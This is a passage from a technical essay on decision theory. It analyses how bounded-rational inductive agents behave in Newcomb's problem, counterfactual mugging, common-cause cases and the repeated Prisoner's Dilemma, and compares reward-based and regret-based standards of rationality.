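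The drawback is that a BRIA has to learn from repetition. An evidential decision theorist who hears that the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time takes one box at the first opportunity. A BRIA facing its first Newcomb problem follows whichever hypothesis happens to win, and the criterion allows it to take both boxes. Even after a million rounds of one-boxing, it has to try two-boxing from time to time, which an evidential decision theorist would never do.

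### When a hypothesis can compute the prediction

Let fₜ be the predictor's forecast, between 0 and 1, that the agent will take one box in round t. The predictor puts 0.9fₜ in the opaque box, so one-boxing pays 0.9fₜ and two-boxing pays 0.9fₜ + 0.1. Suppose an efficiently computable hypothesis can calculate fₜ before the agent chooses. Oesterheld and colleagues do not discuss this case, but the outcome follows from their guaranteed-reward theorem.

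This time the option with the guarantee is two-boxing. A hypothesis can recommend both boxes, promise 0.9fₜ + 0.1 and always be right. In the limit, the agent must therefore average at least

(the average of 0.9fₜ) + 0.1.

What it actually earns on average is

(the average of 0.9fₜ) + 0.1 × (the share of rounds in which it takes both boxes).

That share must therefore approach 1 whatever the forecasts are. If the forecasts are accurate in the long run, their average falls to zero as the agent settles on two-boxing, and the agent's average reward falls to 0.1. A program that always took one box would have earned 0.9 per round from the same predictor.

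One example is a predictor whose forecast is the share of the last 100 rounds in which the agent took one box, which any hypothesis with access to past choices can calculate. An agent that has always taken one box could get 1 by taking both, so it switches, and over the next 100 rounds the amount in the opaque box falls to zero. If it then took one box for 100 rounds, it would earn 44.55 in total, compared with 10 for continuing to take both. But two-boxing pays 0.1 more in each of those rounds, and a myopic agent considers only the current round. An agent that gave enough weight to later rewards could learn to take one box, because doing so increases the amount in the opaque box in later rounds.

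This result is consistent with the earlier one about a perfect predictor, because no predictor can be perfect if a hypothesis can read its forecasts in advance. If one were, the agent would have to average at least 0.9 by the earlier argument, but it would also take both boxes in almost every round, for 0.1 each time. Whenever such a predictor forecast one-boxing, a hypothesis could promise 1 for taking both boxes. The agent would have to accept that promise sooner or later, and the forecast for that round would be wrong. Oesterheld and colleagues used a similar contrarian hypothesis to show that an agent must be slower than the hypotheses it covers.

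Whether a BRIA learns to take one box can therefore depend on how hard the prediction is to compute. A predictor that runs the agent's entire program makes a prediction that the hypotheses can't compute in the time they have. A statistical prediction that takes little compute may be nearly as accurate for an agent with steady habits, but the hypotheses can compute it too, which leads the agent to take both boxes.

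### Transparent boxes

The simplest way to let the agent see the forecast is to make both boxes transparent. In one version of the problem, the predictor fills the large box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone after seeing it full. The agent then looks at both boxes and chooses. A hypothesis can recommend taking both boxes and promise the amount visible in them. This promise is always accurate, so a BRIA learns to take both boxes in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds.

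If the predictor is perfect, a single hypothesis can keep the large box empty forever. This happens with the same two hypotheses as before if the boxes are transparent and each hypothesis promises a reward only when the large box is full. By round 22, the hypothesis that recommends taking both boxes has enough money to win a round in which the large box is full. The predictor foresees this and leaves the box empty. The hypothesis then promises 0 and spends nothing, so it has even more money in the next round, and the predictor leaves the box empty again. With an opaque box, the same hypothesis had to pay for each attempt and could afford only four in a million rounds.

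Evidential decision theory also recommends two-boxing when the boxes are transparent, because the agent can see what they contain and its choice is no longer evidence about their contents. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz noticed when teaching Newcomb's problem that few of his one-boxing students reasoned as evidential decision theorists. Many of them reasoned about committing oneself to one-boxing and agreed, after some discussion, that this reasoning also supported one-boxing with transparent boxes.

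Functional decision theory supports the students' answer. Under this theory, the agent imagines its whole decision procedure giving each possible answer and compares the resulting worlds. If the procedure leaves the small box, the predictor fills the large one. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) therefore recommends taking only the large box even when both are visibly full, but acknowledges that many readers will resist this conclusion.

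### Common causes

Philosophers often test evidential decision theory with cases in which an act and a bad outcome have a common cause. *Egan and Agents* discusses an example that the philosopher Huw Price published in 1991. In it, a certain bodily state tends to make people eat chocolate and later gives them a migraine. The chocolate itself does not cause the migraine, so avoiding it does not help, and a chocolate lover might as well eat it. The better-known *smoking lesion* problem has the same structure, with smoking and cancer in place of chocolate and migraine. Causal decision theory recommends smoking, and a naive form of evidential decision theory recommends abstaining.

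To compare this with Newcomb's problem, let a day without migraine be worth 0.9 and eating chocolate another 0.1. Suppose the bodily state is present on half of all days, and people eat chocolate on 90 per cent of those days and 10 per cent of other days. An evidential decision theorist who applied these figures to their own choice would expect 0.19 from eating chocolate and 0.81 from abstaining. These are also the average payoffs of two-boxing and one-boxing against a predictor that is right 90 per cent of the time.

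A BRIA learns only from its own rounds, so statistics about other people do not affect what it learns. If its auction runs the same way whether or not the state is present, the agent has a migraine on half the days it eats chocolate and half the days it abstains. Eating then earns an average reward of 0.55 and abstaining 0.45, so the agent learns to eat the chocolate.

The agent will abstain, as it takes one box in Newcomb's problem, only if two conditions hold. First, the share of days without migraine when this agent abstains must exceed the share when it eats by more than 1/9, including days when it is testing a hypothesis. Second, no hypothesis can detect the state beforehand, for instance from a craving. A hypothesis that did so could predict whether a migraine was coming and recommend chocolate with a promise that was always right. Evidential decision theorists have long made a similar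 reply, known as the tickle defence. They argue that once a person has noticed the craving, giving in to it is no further evidence of illness.

These conditions are hard to meet in the chocolate example, because the state would have to influence the agent's computation without any hypothesis being able to detect this. A predictor that runs the agent's program meets them easily, because the program is then a common cause of the choice and the prediction, and the hypotheses are too slow to compute what the program will do.

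### Counterfactual mugging

In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the agent would be better off if it could choose without looking. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* describes a more extreme case. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The agent hears about the arrangement only after the coin has landed tails, so it could not commit in advance. Nesov asks whether giving up $100 for a purely counterfactual benefit can count as winning.

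On the scale from 0 to 1, let the agent receive 0.5 on tails if it refuses and 0.4 if it pays. On heads it has nothing to decide and receives 0.5 + 0.4g, where g is the predictor's forecast that the agent would have paid on tails. The hypotheses can see the coin and compute g. If the forecasts are accurate, the averages are as follows:

| | Tails | Heads | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that always pays | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
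| Agent that always refuses | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The guaranteed-reward theorem implies that a BRIA refuses to pay. A hypothesis can recommend refusing and promise 0.5 on tails, and promise 0.5 + 0.4g on heads. These promises are always accurate, so the agent must average at least as much as the hypothesis promises. Each time the agent pays, it earns 0.1 less than promised and never makes this up in another round, so the share of rounds in which it pays must approach zero. Accurate forecasts of payment then also approach zero, and the agent's average reward approaches 0.5.

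To make the agent pay on tails, a hypothesis would have to bid more than 0.5 in the auction, and it would get back only 0.4. It could cover the loss only by making a profit on heads, but other hypotheses can read g and bid almost the full reward there, so no profit remains. The readability of g matters because, if no hypothesis could predict the reward on heads, the agent's estimates on heads could stay below its rewards, and the surplus could offset an equally large overestimate on tails. The criterion applies only to the average over all rounds, so it might then allow the agent to pay.

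The agent refuses because it chooses after the toss. Suppose instead that it chose a rule before each toss, either to pay on tails or to refuse, and the predictor foresaw its choice. Each rule would then be a lottery, averaging 0.65 for paying and 0.5 for refusing, and a BRIA would learn to choose the paying rule. In his AXRP interview, Oesterheld describes applying BRIAs to whole policies in this way when a task comes in separate episodes, although he calls it a relatively boring solution.

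### Why a logical inductor cannot go back to its prior

Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, applies the same idea to every choice. The agent picks the policy that looks best before it takes its observations into account, and then follows it. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes choosing whole policies as one of two ideas behind Dai's theory. A Bayesian agent can choose this way because it has a prior, a fixed set of starting beliefs that determines its later beliefs as evidence comes in. After seeing tails, it can still work out which policy looks best under the prior.

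Garrabrant's second obstacle to basing decisions on logical induction is that a logical inductor has no such prior. If the coin is a digit of pi and the agent has calculated it, the price of "the digit is 1" is now close to either $0 or $1. The market reached its present prices through trading, which also changed the traders' wealth, and not by updating a complete set of earlier beliefs on one new fact. Garrabrant knew of no way to combine updateless choice with beliefs formed like this.

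His own example again offers a choice between a five and a ten, worth 0.005 and 0.010. Each day the agent also sees a random bit, 0 or 1, that a powerful predictor does not know. When the bit is 1, the agent gets a bonus of up to 0.1, in proportion to the predictor's confidence that the agent would take the five if the bit were 0. The best rule is to take the five when the bit is 0 and the ten when it is 1, which averages 0.0575. The agent instead always takes the ten and averages 0.010, because there is no bonus to gain when the bit is 0, and when the bit is 1, its choice cannot change what it would have done if the bit had been 0.

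A BRIA has even less basis for working out what it would have wanted before it saw the coin, because the auction records each hypothesis's wealth but no beliefs that the agent could use to do this.

### Arguments for and against paying

The main reason to call the refusal a defect is that it makes the agent's way of choosing unstable. Before the toss, an agent that understood the arrangement would want to commit to paying, and if it could rewrite its own program, it would replace its decision procedure. A decision theory is reflectively stable if an agent that follows it would not want to make such a change. Garrabrant regards instability as a bad sign for any decision theory, partly because it makes the agent's eventual behaviour hard to understand. *Functional Decision Theory* describes its own theory as reflectively stable, as far as anyone knows, in all fair problems, roughly those that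 reward agents for their choices and not for how they make them.

The objection has more practical force in cases of blackmail. In an example from *Functional Decision Theory*, a blackmailer sends a letter demanding $1,000 to people she expects to pay, and any recipient who refuses loses $1,000,000. She wrongly expects a refuser to pay 0.09 per cent of the time, so someone who always refuses loses $900 on average, while someone who always pays receives a letter every time and loses $1,000. Once a letter has arrived, however, paying costs less than refusing. By the guaranteed-reward theorem, a BRIA that can see the letter learns to pay, so it keeps receiving letters.

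Keeping secrets involves the same problem. *Embedded Agency* describes a card game in which a player may show her card or keep it hidden. Hiding a low card gains her nothing at the time, but if she always shows her low cards, a hidden card must be high. To protect her high cards, she has to hide the low ones too. Demski and Garrabrant show that this game is equivalent to counterfactual mugging.

The argument against paying is that an agent that has seen tails knows paying will only cost it money. Paying would mean acting on beliefs it now knows are out of date, and if the agent has limited computing power, those beliefs may also have been poor to begin with. Demski and Garrabrant, who find updateless decision theory elegant, concede that it only makes sense if the earlier self can foresee every situation that might arise. If an agent keeps thinking of new possibilities, its earlier self could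 not have planned for them.

A defender of BRIAs can add that the agent will commit itself when it can. If each round began with an offer to bind the agent to paying on tails, and the round's reward included the payoff from the coin flip that followed, a BRIA would learn to accept.

This defence works best for a single, unexpected toss, where the agent never receives the benefit of paying. It is less convincing when the toss is repeated, because an agent that refuses to pay then receives 0.5 on heads instead of 0.9, and loses an average of 0.15 per round compared with an agent that always pays. This loss is in the same rewards that the theory uses to evaluate an agent. The criterion does not detect the loss because it scores each hypothesis separately on the reward in each round, and the benefit of paying on tails goes to whichever hypothesis wins on heads.

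### Deciding before the prediction is readable

Abram Demski, who helped develop the BRIA theory, has suggested that an agent could make some decisions early in its deliberation, before it knows too much. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, he runs a logical inductor for a short time and uses its prices to choose a policy. The policy is a program that takes the prices of a longer-running inductor as input and returns an act. The agent can still use what it learns later, but only as the chosen policy allows.

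In a counterfactual mugging that uses a digit of pi as the coin, this agent learns to pay, provided the early stage is too short to calculate the digit. At that stage, heads and tails look equally likely, so the policy of paying has the higher expected reward. The agent doesn't need a prior because the early prices take its place.

The same method leads to one-boxing against a predictor weaker than the agent. Such a predictor cannot follow the agent's deliberation to the end, and the agent has time to calculate the prediction exactly. An ordinary agent would do so and take both boxes. But if the early stage, in which the agent chooses its policy, is short enough, the predictor can run that stage and find out which policy was chosen. The agent then does best with a policy that predictably takes one box. If the predictor fills the box whenever it expects one-boxing with a probability of at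 least 95 per cent, the best policy is to take one box just over 95 per cent of the time. With the present payoffs, that earns about 0.905, slightly more than always taking one box.

The guaranteed-reward theorem suggests a way to do the same with an auction. The hypotheses bid on rules for the round instead of on acts, and they get too little time to compute the forecast. If the predictor can run this short auction, the rule of taking one box yields a reward of 0.9 whenever the agent adopts it, and the rule of taking both yields 0.1. A BRIA that chooses among such rules learns to take one box, even though its hypotheses could compute the forecast with more time.

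It is hard to say how early the agent should decide. If it decides too early, it may bind itself to a foolish policy because the prices are still chaotic, but if it waits too long, it already knows the digit or the prediction. With a shorter early stage, the agent can pay in more muggings, including those with digits that are easy to calculate, but it takes longer to learn sensible policies and has to take stranger possibilities seriously. Demski calls the method a dirty trick and offers no principled way to choose the moment. He suspects that there is no uniquely correct stage at which an agent should look at its problem.

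## Received reward or regret as the standard of rationality

The BRIA criterion compares an agent's rewards with what the hypotheses promised. The usual standard for learning from expert advice compares them with what the agent would have earned by following each expert, where an expert is a hypothesis without the promises. The shortfall is the agent's regret against that expert. A learner meets this standard, sometimes called Hannan consistency, if its average regret against every expert shrinks to zero or below. Calculating regret requires specifying what rewards the untaken options would have given. If we hold the prediction fixed in Newcomb's problem, a one-boxer has a regret of 0.1 in every round against an expert that recommends two-boxing, however much the one-boxer earns.

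### Regret on the Simplified Adversarial Offer

Suppose a deterministic agent facing this offer takes a₀, the sure 1/2, in a share x of the rounds. The agent earns x/2 on average, because a₁ pays nothing when the agent takes it. With the payoffs held fixed, always taking a₀ would have earned 1/2 on average, and always taking a₁ would have earned x, because a₁ was worth 1 only in the rounds when the agent took a₀. The average regret against the better of these two constant choices is therefore max(1/2, x) − x/2.

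| Share of rounds with a₀ | Agent earns | Always a₀ | Always a₁ | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The regret never falls below 0.25 per round, so no deterministic agent is Hannan consistent here. The agent with the lowest regret earns only half as much as one that always takes a₀. A BRIA's reward and regret both approach their highest possible values.

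Randomisation removes the problem if the referee cannot foresee the agent's coin tosses. Suppose the referee runs the program with fresh tosses, and a₁ pays 1 if that run picks a₀. If the program picks a₀ with probability x, a₁ is worth x on average, and the agent earns x/2 + (1 − x)x. At x = 1/2 both options are worth 1/2, the agent earns 1/2 and its regret is zero. Oesterheld and colleagues cite Exp4, which randomises its choices, as an algorithm whose average regret vanishes under this assumption.

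The agent could earn more than that. At x = 3/4 it earns 0.5625, but its regret rises to 0.1875, because always taking a₁ would have earned 0.75. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that the regret standard does not require an agent to make the best use of randomness. If each round's options included this mixture and a few others like it, the theorem for lotteries implies that a BRIA would average at least 0.5625.

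### Low regret and low reward

Oesterheld and colleagues also describe a version of Newcomb's problem in which minimising regret means minimising reward. Let p be the probability that the agent takes the first option, which plays the role of one-boxing. The first option pays 1/4 + p/2, and the second pays p/4 more. The agent always gets at least what the first option pays, and it gets the extra p/4 with probability 1 − p, so

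expected reward = 1/4 + p/2 + p(1 − p)/4.

The second option would have paid the extra p/4 every time. The agent misses it with probability p, so its regret is p²/4.

| p | First option pays | Second option pays | Expected reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Reward and regret both rise with p. An agent that minimises regret therefore never takes the first option and receives a reward of 0.25, although it could have received 0.75. For a deterministic BRIA, p is either 0 or 1 in each round, so the first option gives 0.75 whenever the agent takes it, and the agent learns to take it.

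A causal decision theorist might accept the lower reward, since the second option does yield more once the prediction is fixed. This defense is harder to make in another variant, where both options yield the same reward once the prediction is fixed. Regret is then zero whatever the agent does, so every learner is Hannan consistent, including one that always takes the second option and earns 0.25. Always taking the first option would earn 0.75, and even by causal reasoning the agent would lose nothing by doing so.

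The loss can be larger when an option pays well only as long as the agent rarely takes it. Suppose option A pays 0.8 and option B pays 1 in any round where the agent's probability of taking B is at most 0.1, and both pay nothing in other rounds. An agent that takes B with probability 0.1 earns 0.82 per round on average. Always taking B would have earned 1 in those rounds, so the agent's regret is 0.18 per round. In rounds where both options pay nothing, its regret is zero. A Hannan-consistent learner must therefore take B with probability above 0.1 in all but a vanishing share of rounds, and its average reward goes to zero.

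### Requiring an agent to randomise

Oesterheld and colleagues concede that artificial agents can nearly always randomise independently. To predict the choices of a program that uses pseudo-random numbers, an adversary would need the source code, the exact state of the machine, and all the random input the program receives, such as a video stream or the output of a hardware random number generator. People find it harder to randomise, but none of these theories applies directly to people.

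They still object to the requirement, because a theory of choice should assume as little as possible about the problems an agent will face, and some agents might have no independent source of randomness. They say it would be odd for a theory of learning to depend on such cases being rare at present.

In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow illustrates what can go wrong in such a case with a game show that bans coins and dice. The player chooses between two envelopes. Envelope Y always holds $20. Envelope X holds $100 if a predictor expected the player to take Y, and nothing otherwise. The predictions are right 90 per cent of the time. If a player takes X seven times in eight, X holds the $100 in 20 per cent of rounds, so each envelope holds $20 on average. If her choices were independent of the predictions, she would average $20 and have no regret. But the predictor foresees most of her individual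 choices, so she averages only $11.25, while someone who always takes Y gets $20. A BRIA that kept playing this game would learn to take Y.

The practical reply seems strong enough for most artificial agents, except those whose opponent can copy their complete state, since the copy would make the same "random" choices. However, the Newcomb variant does not depend on this dispute, because its predictor knows only the probability p. Even if the agent randomises independently, minimising regret still leaves it with 0.25.

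### The causal reply to "why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers have long asked two-boxers why they aren't rich if they are so smart. David Lewis replied in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that two-boxers never had any choice about the million. Their opaque boxes were already empty when they chose, because the predictor had reserved the million for irrational people. By this reasoning, the high rewards of a one-boxing BRIA show only that the predictor fills the box when the agent is going to take it alone.

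A causal theorist can also object that the BRIA setting leaves the untaken option's reward undefined, and so omits the fact she considers decisive, that a one-boxer gives up an extra 0.1. In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells makes a similar complaint about arguments from expected returns. The expected return on an option is its evidential expected value, so anyone who assumes that rational choices maximise expected return has already assumed evidential decision theory.

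Wells compares Newcomb's problem with one in which an observer fills the opaque box for people with blue eyes. A blue-eyed player takes one box every month and usually gets $1,000,000, while a green-eyed player takes both and usually gets $1,000. The blue-eyed player is richer because of eye colour, and would have been richer still by taking both boxes. Wells then imagines that Newcomb's predictor scans the brain for a property that one-boxers tend to have. He thinks this predictor also gives some players better opportunities than others, so their earnings do not show who chose well.

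A BRIA would learn to take both boxes and so avoid the blue-eyed player's mistake, because, as in the chocolate example, it learns only from its own rounds, and its eyes are the same colour in all of them. It would do the same if the brain scan detected a lasting trait. When the prediction varies with the agent's choice, a causal theorist can still object that comparing the rounds is unfair, because the predictor left the box empty in the rounds when the agent tested two-boxing.

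Gallow presents the dispute as a conversation between Erica, who takes one box, and Chloe, who takes two. Chloe eventually proposes to judge a choice by the wealth it creates, as one would judge an heir's investments without giving him credit for his inheritance. To find the regret of a choice, she calculates what the alternative would have earned on average, given the predictions that accompany the choice, and subtracts what the choice earned. The regret is $1,000 for one-boxing and −$1,000 for two-boxing.

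By the same measure, Chloe should take X in the envelope game. Taking X earns $10 on average when Y would have paid $20, so the regret is $10. Taking Y earns $20, but X would then have paid $90 on average, so the regret is $70. Chloe ends up with half as much as Erica and accepts this, because she thinks irrational choices can earn more than rational ones.

Lewis did not expect his reply to convert one-boxers. He imagined a predictor who promises the million to anyone he expects to make the choice that is irrational under evidential theory. The promise would make that choice strong evidence of getting the million, and therefore rational under the same theory, which is a contradiction. So a one-boxer can consistently hold that rational people should always expect to end up richer, while a two-boxer can consistently deny it, which Lewis called a standoff.

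### Whether two-boxers had the opportunity

In *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, Ahmed (2019) challenges the claim that two-boxers had no opportunity to get the million. In his example, Jones can press button O, which pays $1,000, or button M, which pays nothing. A certain brain pattern always occurs before Jones chooses M, though it does not guarantee that he will. If a chip detects the pattern, an observer called Black reprograms the machine so that either button pays an extra $1,000,000. Jones knows all this, presses O and receives $1,000.

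Ahmed argues that Jones had the opportunity to press M, since Black would have done nothing to stop him. Black had also made sure that nobody could press M without getting the million, so Jones had an opportunity to get it. The argument relies on a view about free will, made famous by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, that someone can remove a person's alternatives just by standing ready to intervene. A causal theorist can reject that view. She can also reply that without the brain pattern, Jones was in no position to press M.

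The guaranteed-reward theorem uses a notion of opportunity close to Ahmed's, since it considers only what an option pays when the agent takes it.

### Judging decision theories by their success

Greene (2018) argues in *Success-First Decision Theories* that people should test decision theories as they test medicines, by their results. An experimenter who varies only the act and holds the prediction fixed finds that two-boxing always adds $1,000. If the experimenter varies the decision theory instead, the predictor responds to the difference, and people whose theory recommends one-boxing tend to get the million. Greene thinks the disagreement over Newcomb's problem is about whether to vary the act or the theory. His approach gives one-boxers a causal argument, because the theory a person follows influences the prediction.

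Judging rationality by received reward does not support evidential decision theory, or a BRIA that chooses one act at a time. Both take two boxes when the boxes are transparent, and would be richer if they followed a theory that recommends leaving the visible $1,000. The same standard also counts against a BRIA's refusal to pay in counterfactual mugging.

Evidential theorists can even end up poorer than causal theorists. In a game from Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, a player sees a coin toss and announces "Up" or "Down". A predictor who has foreseen the player's strategy, but not the coin, then guesses how the coin landed. The player receives:

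| Coin and announcement | Predictor guesses heads | Predictor guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, Down | 0 | 44 |

Everyone says "Up" after heads. If a player also says "Up" after tails, her answer reveals nothing about the coin, so the predictor has to guess at random. After tails, an evidential theorist expects 34 from "Up" and 44 from "Down", so she says "Down". Her answers therefore reveal how the coin landed, and she gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42. Gallow has defended a causal theory on which a player should minimise regret when choosing between two options. A player who follows it says "Up" both times and averages 127.

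The 400 determines which theorist earns more, although neither theory takes it into account after tails. If it were below 60, the evidential theorist would earn more. Weatherson concludes that evidential theorists cannot consistently cite their riches as an argument for their theory. A BRIA that chooses after seeing the coin can lose money in the same way, but one that chooses a whole strategy before the toss would learn to say "Up" every time.

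Wells had earlier described a case in which a fair coin decides whether a box holds a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 bill. The player can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. Before choosing, she can look at a light or pay $2,000 to avoid seeing it. The light depends on both the coin and a prediction of whether she will pay for the box. An evidential theorist who sees the light pays for the box whether the light is on or off, because paying is evidence that it holds the cheque. She knows this in advance and pays the $2,000 to avoid seeing the light, so she loses $1,000 on average. A causal theorist looks at the light, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average.

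Ahmed (2020) replies in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* that Wells has not described a decision problem in which evidential theorists do worse with the same opportunities. According to Weatherson, Ahmed thinks the comparison is unfair because the two players expect to choose differently later and so start with different evidence. Weatherson answers that one-boxers and two-boxers also have different expectations in Newcomb's problem, so this objection would defeat the original argument too. That seems right, at least if a difference in what players expect themselves to do is enough to make a comparison unfair.

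### From many rounds to a single choice

The BRIA criterion concerns only the long run, so it doesn't determine what someone who faces Newcomb's problem once should do. In Gallow's dialogue, Erica tries to connect the two cases by arguing that whatever is rational once is rational every time one faces the same choice, and that over many rounds a player's average earnings almost certainly come close to the expected return. Chloe replies that the predictor could make all his predictions before the first round. The millions would then already be in place, and giving up $1,000 each round would not add to them.

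Chloe says she would reconsider two-boxing if her early choices influenced later predictions, but a myopic BRIA takes both boxes even against the predictor who uses its last 100 choices.

Wells's players also face their problem every month, but he stipulates that they always believe the choice is a one-off and that they lose their memories between rounds. A BRIA could not learn under those conditions, because it uses the results of past choices to change how it chooses. Wells's repetitions only show the average result of a fixed way of choosing.

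Causal theorists accept that the rewards a BRIA learns from are real. In *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019), an overseer scores an agent's choices, and the agent tries to get a high score. Oesterheld notes that even a two-boxer, once she has asked for both boxes, must expect to receive only about $1,000, though she denies that she should have used this estimate to decide. But an agent that learns from its scores will use whatever scores the overseer gives it. A causal theorist who scores the agent by its likely earnings may therefore find that it learns to take one box.

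She could instead score each act by its causal expected value, holding fixed the probability that the box is full. Two-boxing would then always score 0.1 more, and a BRIA that received these scores as rewards would learn to take both boxes if its hypotheses could calculate the scores.

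## Two bidding agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma and other games

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that two BRIAs playing the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly can cooperate in nearly every round, although each considers only the present round's reward. Under the same theorem, they can also defect almost always, or one can exploit the other. The proof depends on agents that are very selective about when they test their hypotheses.

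Suppose each player receives these rewards:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0.6 | 0 |
| Defect | 1 | 0.2 |

### What the folk theorem says

A player's pure maximin payoff is the most it can guarantee itself with a single fixed action. Here it is 0.2, because defecting always yields at least 0.2 and cooperating may yield nothing.

A pattern of joint play is a set of frequencies for the four combinations of moves. By the theorem, if a pattern gives each player strictly more than its maximin payoff, then for any two classes of hypotheses there are two BRIAs whose play settles as close to that pattern as one likes. Conversely, every BRIA whose class contains the simplest hypotheses averages at least its maximin payoff in the limit. This half of the theorem follows from the guaranteed-reward theorem, using the hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises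 0.2.

Mutual cooperation gives each player 0.6, so the theorem covers it. The theorem also covers a pattern in which player 2 always cooperates and player 1 defects in 65 per cent of rounds. Player 1 then averages 0.86 and player 2 averages 0.21, just above the minimum.

The "folk theorems" are a family of older results about repeated games in which players care about later rounds. *Iterated Regret Minimization* (2008) states that in the Prisoner's Dilemma, players who care enough about the future have an equilibrium for every possible frequency of mutual cooperation. Threats make this possible. A player who defects against a cooperator gains 0.4 at once, but loses 0.4 in every later round if the other player responds by defecting forever. With these payoffs, the threat deters anyone who gives each round at least half the weight of the one before. A BRIA gives later rounds no weight, so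 only punishment in the same round as the defection can deter it.

The minimum payoff is also lower than in repeated games. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and the first gets 1 if the coins match while the second gets 1 if they differ. Either choice can pay 0, so the pure maximin payoff is 0, and the theorem is consistent with a BRIA winning only one round in ten forever. The repeated-game theorem, in the form given in *fixed points in mortal population games*, requires more than the minimax payoff, which in a two-player game equals what a player can guarantee by randomising, or 1/2 in matching pennies. By the theorem for lotteries, a BRIA would also average at least 1/2 if its options included a coin toss that the other player couldn't foresee.

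### Cooperating in 90 per cent of rounds

To prove the first half of the theorem, Oesterheld and colleagues let the two players jointly draw each round's type at random, independently of all the hypotheses. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the types could be as follows:

| Type of round | Share of rounds | Player 1 | Player 2 | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | 90% | Cooperates | Cooperates | 0.6 and 0.6 |
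| Player 1 tests advice to cooperate | 2.5% | Cooperates | Defects | 0 and 1 |
| Player 1 tests advice to defect | 2.5% | Defects | Defects | 0.2 and 0.2 |
| Player 2 tests advice to cooperate | 2.5% | Defects | Cooperates | 1 and 0 |
| Player 2 tests advice to defect | 2.5% | Defects | Defects | 0.2 and 0.2 |

Both players estimate 0.4 in every round. Whenever one player tests an action, the other makes the move that is worst for that action, which in this game is always to defect.

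Neither player overestimates, because each averages 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.025 × (0 + 0.2 + 1 + 0.2) = 0.575, well above the estimate of 0.4.

Coverage depends only on hypotheses that promise more than 0.4 infinitely often. Each time such a hypothesis outpromises the agent, the agent has a 2.5 per cent chance of testing it in that round, so with probability 1 the agent tests it infinitely often. The reward from a test is 0.2 if the hypothesis recommends defecting and 0 if it recommends cooperating. Since the promise was above 0.4, every test lowers the hypothesis's record by more than 0.2, so the record falls without bound.

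Suppose a hypothesis always recommends defecting and promises 0.9. The agent rejects it in every round and tests it in one round in forty. Each test yields a reward of 0.2, 0.7 less than promised. After 1,000 rounds and about 25 tests, the record is about −17.5. The agent has therefore met the requirement for rejecting this hypothesis and can go on cooperating.

Making the test rounds rarer can bring the pattern closer to constant cooperation. But the share of test rounds can't simply shrink to zero over time. A hypothesis that outpromises the agent only in rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on might then be tested only finitely many times, in which case the agent would fail to cover it.

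### How selective testing makes this possible

In the construction, the hypothesis that promises 0.9 for defecting fails because player 2 always defects when player 1 tests it. The tests therefore give no information about the other 90 per cent of rounds. Player 2 cooperates in 92.5 per cent of all rounds, so if player 1's tests were independent of player 2's moves, defecting would earn an average of 0.925 × 1 + 0.075 × 0.2 = 0.94. This would exceed the promise by 0.04 per test, and player 1 could reject the hypothesis only finitely often.

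The agent also rejects good advice. Suppose a hypothesis recommends cooperating and promises 0.5. In nine rounds out of ten, the agent cooperates and receives 0.6, but it leaves those rounds out of the test set, which contains only rounds in which player 2 defects. Each test round lowers the hypothesis's record by 0.5, so the agent permanently rejects the hypothesis, even though it recommends what the agent usually does and promises less than the agent usually gets. If the agent counted every round in which it cooperated, the record would rise by about 0.08 per round, and the agent would have to raise its estimate to 0.5.

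In the earlier example, a hypothesis that distinguished rich rounds from poor ones could make up for such biased testing, but no hypothesis can do so here because none can predict which rounds will be tests.

The agents in this proof also don't learn anything, because their estimate is fixed and their moves follow a schedule that no hypothesis can influence. They satisfy the definition of a BRIA, but they are more like players carrying out a prior agreement than agents discovering that cooperation leads to higher rewards. The theorem therefore shows that BRIAs can cooperate, but it gives little reason to expect cooperation from agents whose designers have never met.

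The timetable must be unpredictable. Suppose one of player 1's hypotheses predicted the cooperative rounds and recommended defecting, with a promise of 1 in those rounds and 0 in all others. Tests in the other rounds could not lower its record, and a test in a cooperative round would give a reward of exactly 1 as long as player 2 kept to the timetable. Player 1 could reject this hypothesis only finitely often, so player 1 would have to average at least 0.9, which is impossible while cooperating for 0.6.

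If each player has hypotheses that can compute the other's moves, both players must defect in all but a vanishing share of rounds, for the same reason that a BRIA takes both boxes when it can compute the forecast in Newcomb's problem.

### Copies and near-copies

Two exact copies of the same agent can cooperate without such a timetable. As Oesterheld explains on AXRP, whenever a hypothesis that recommends defecting wins the auction in one copy, the same hypothesis wins in the other. Defecting therefore always yields a reward of 0.2 and cooperating 0.6, so by the guaranteed-reward theorem both copies learn to cooperate.

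For example, suppose each copy's auction has two hypotheses with the usual allowances of 1/(n i²). The first recommends cooperating and promises 0.6, and the second recommends defecting and promises 1. The second hypothesis wins eight times in the first million rounds, starting with rounds 7, 33, 162, 801 and 3,966. Each time, both copies defect, and the hypothesis pays about 0.6 and gets back 0.2.

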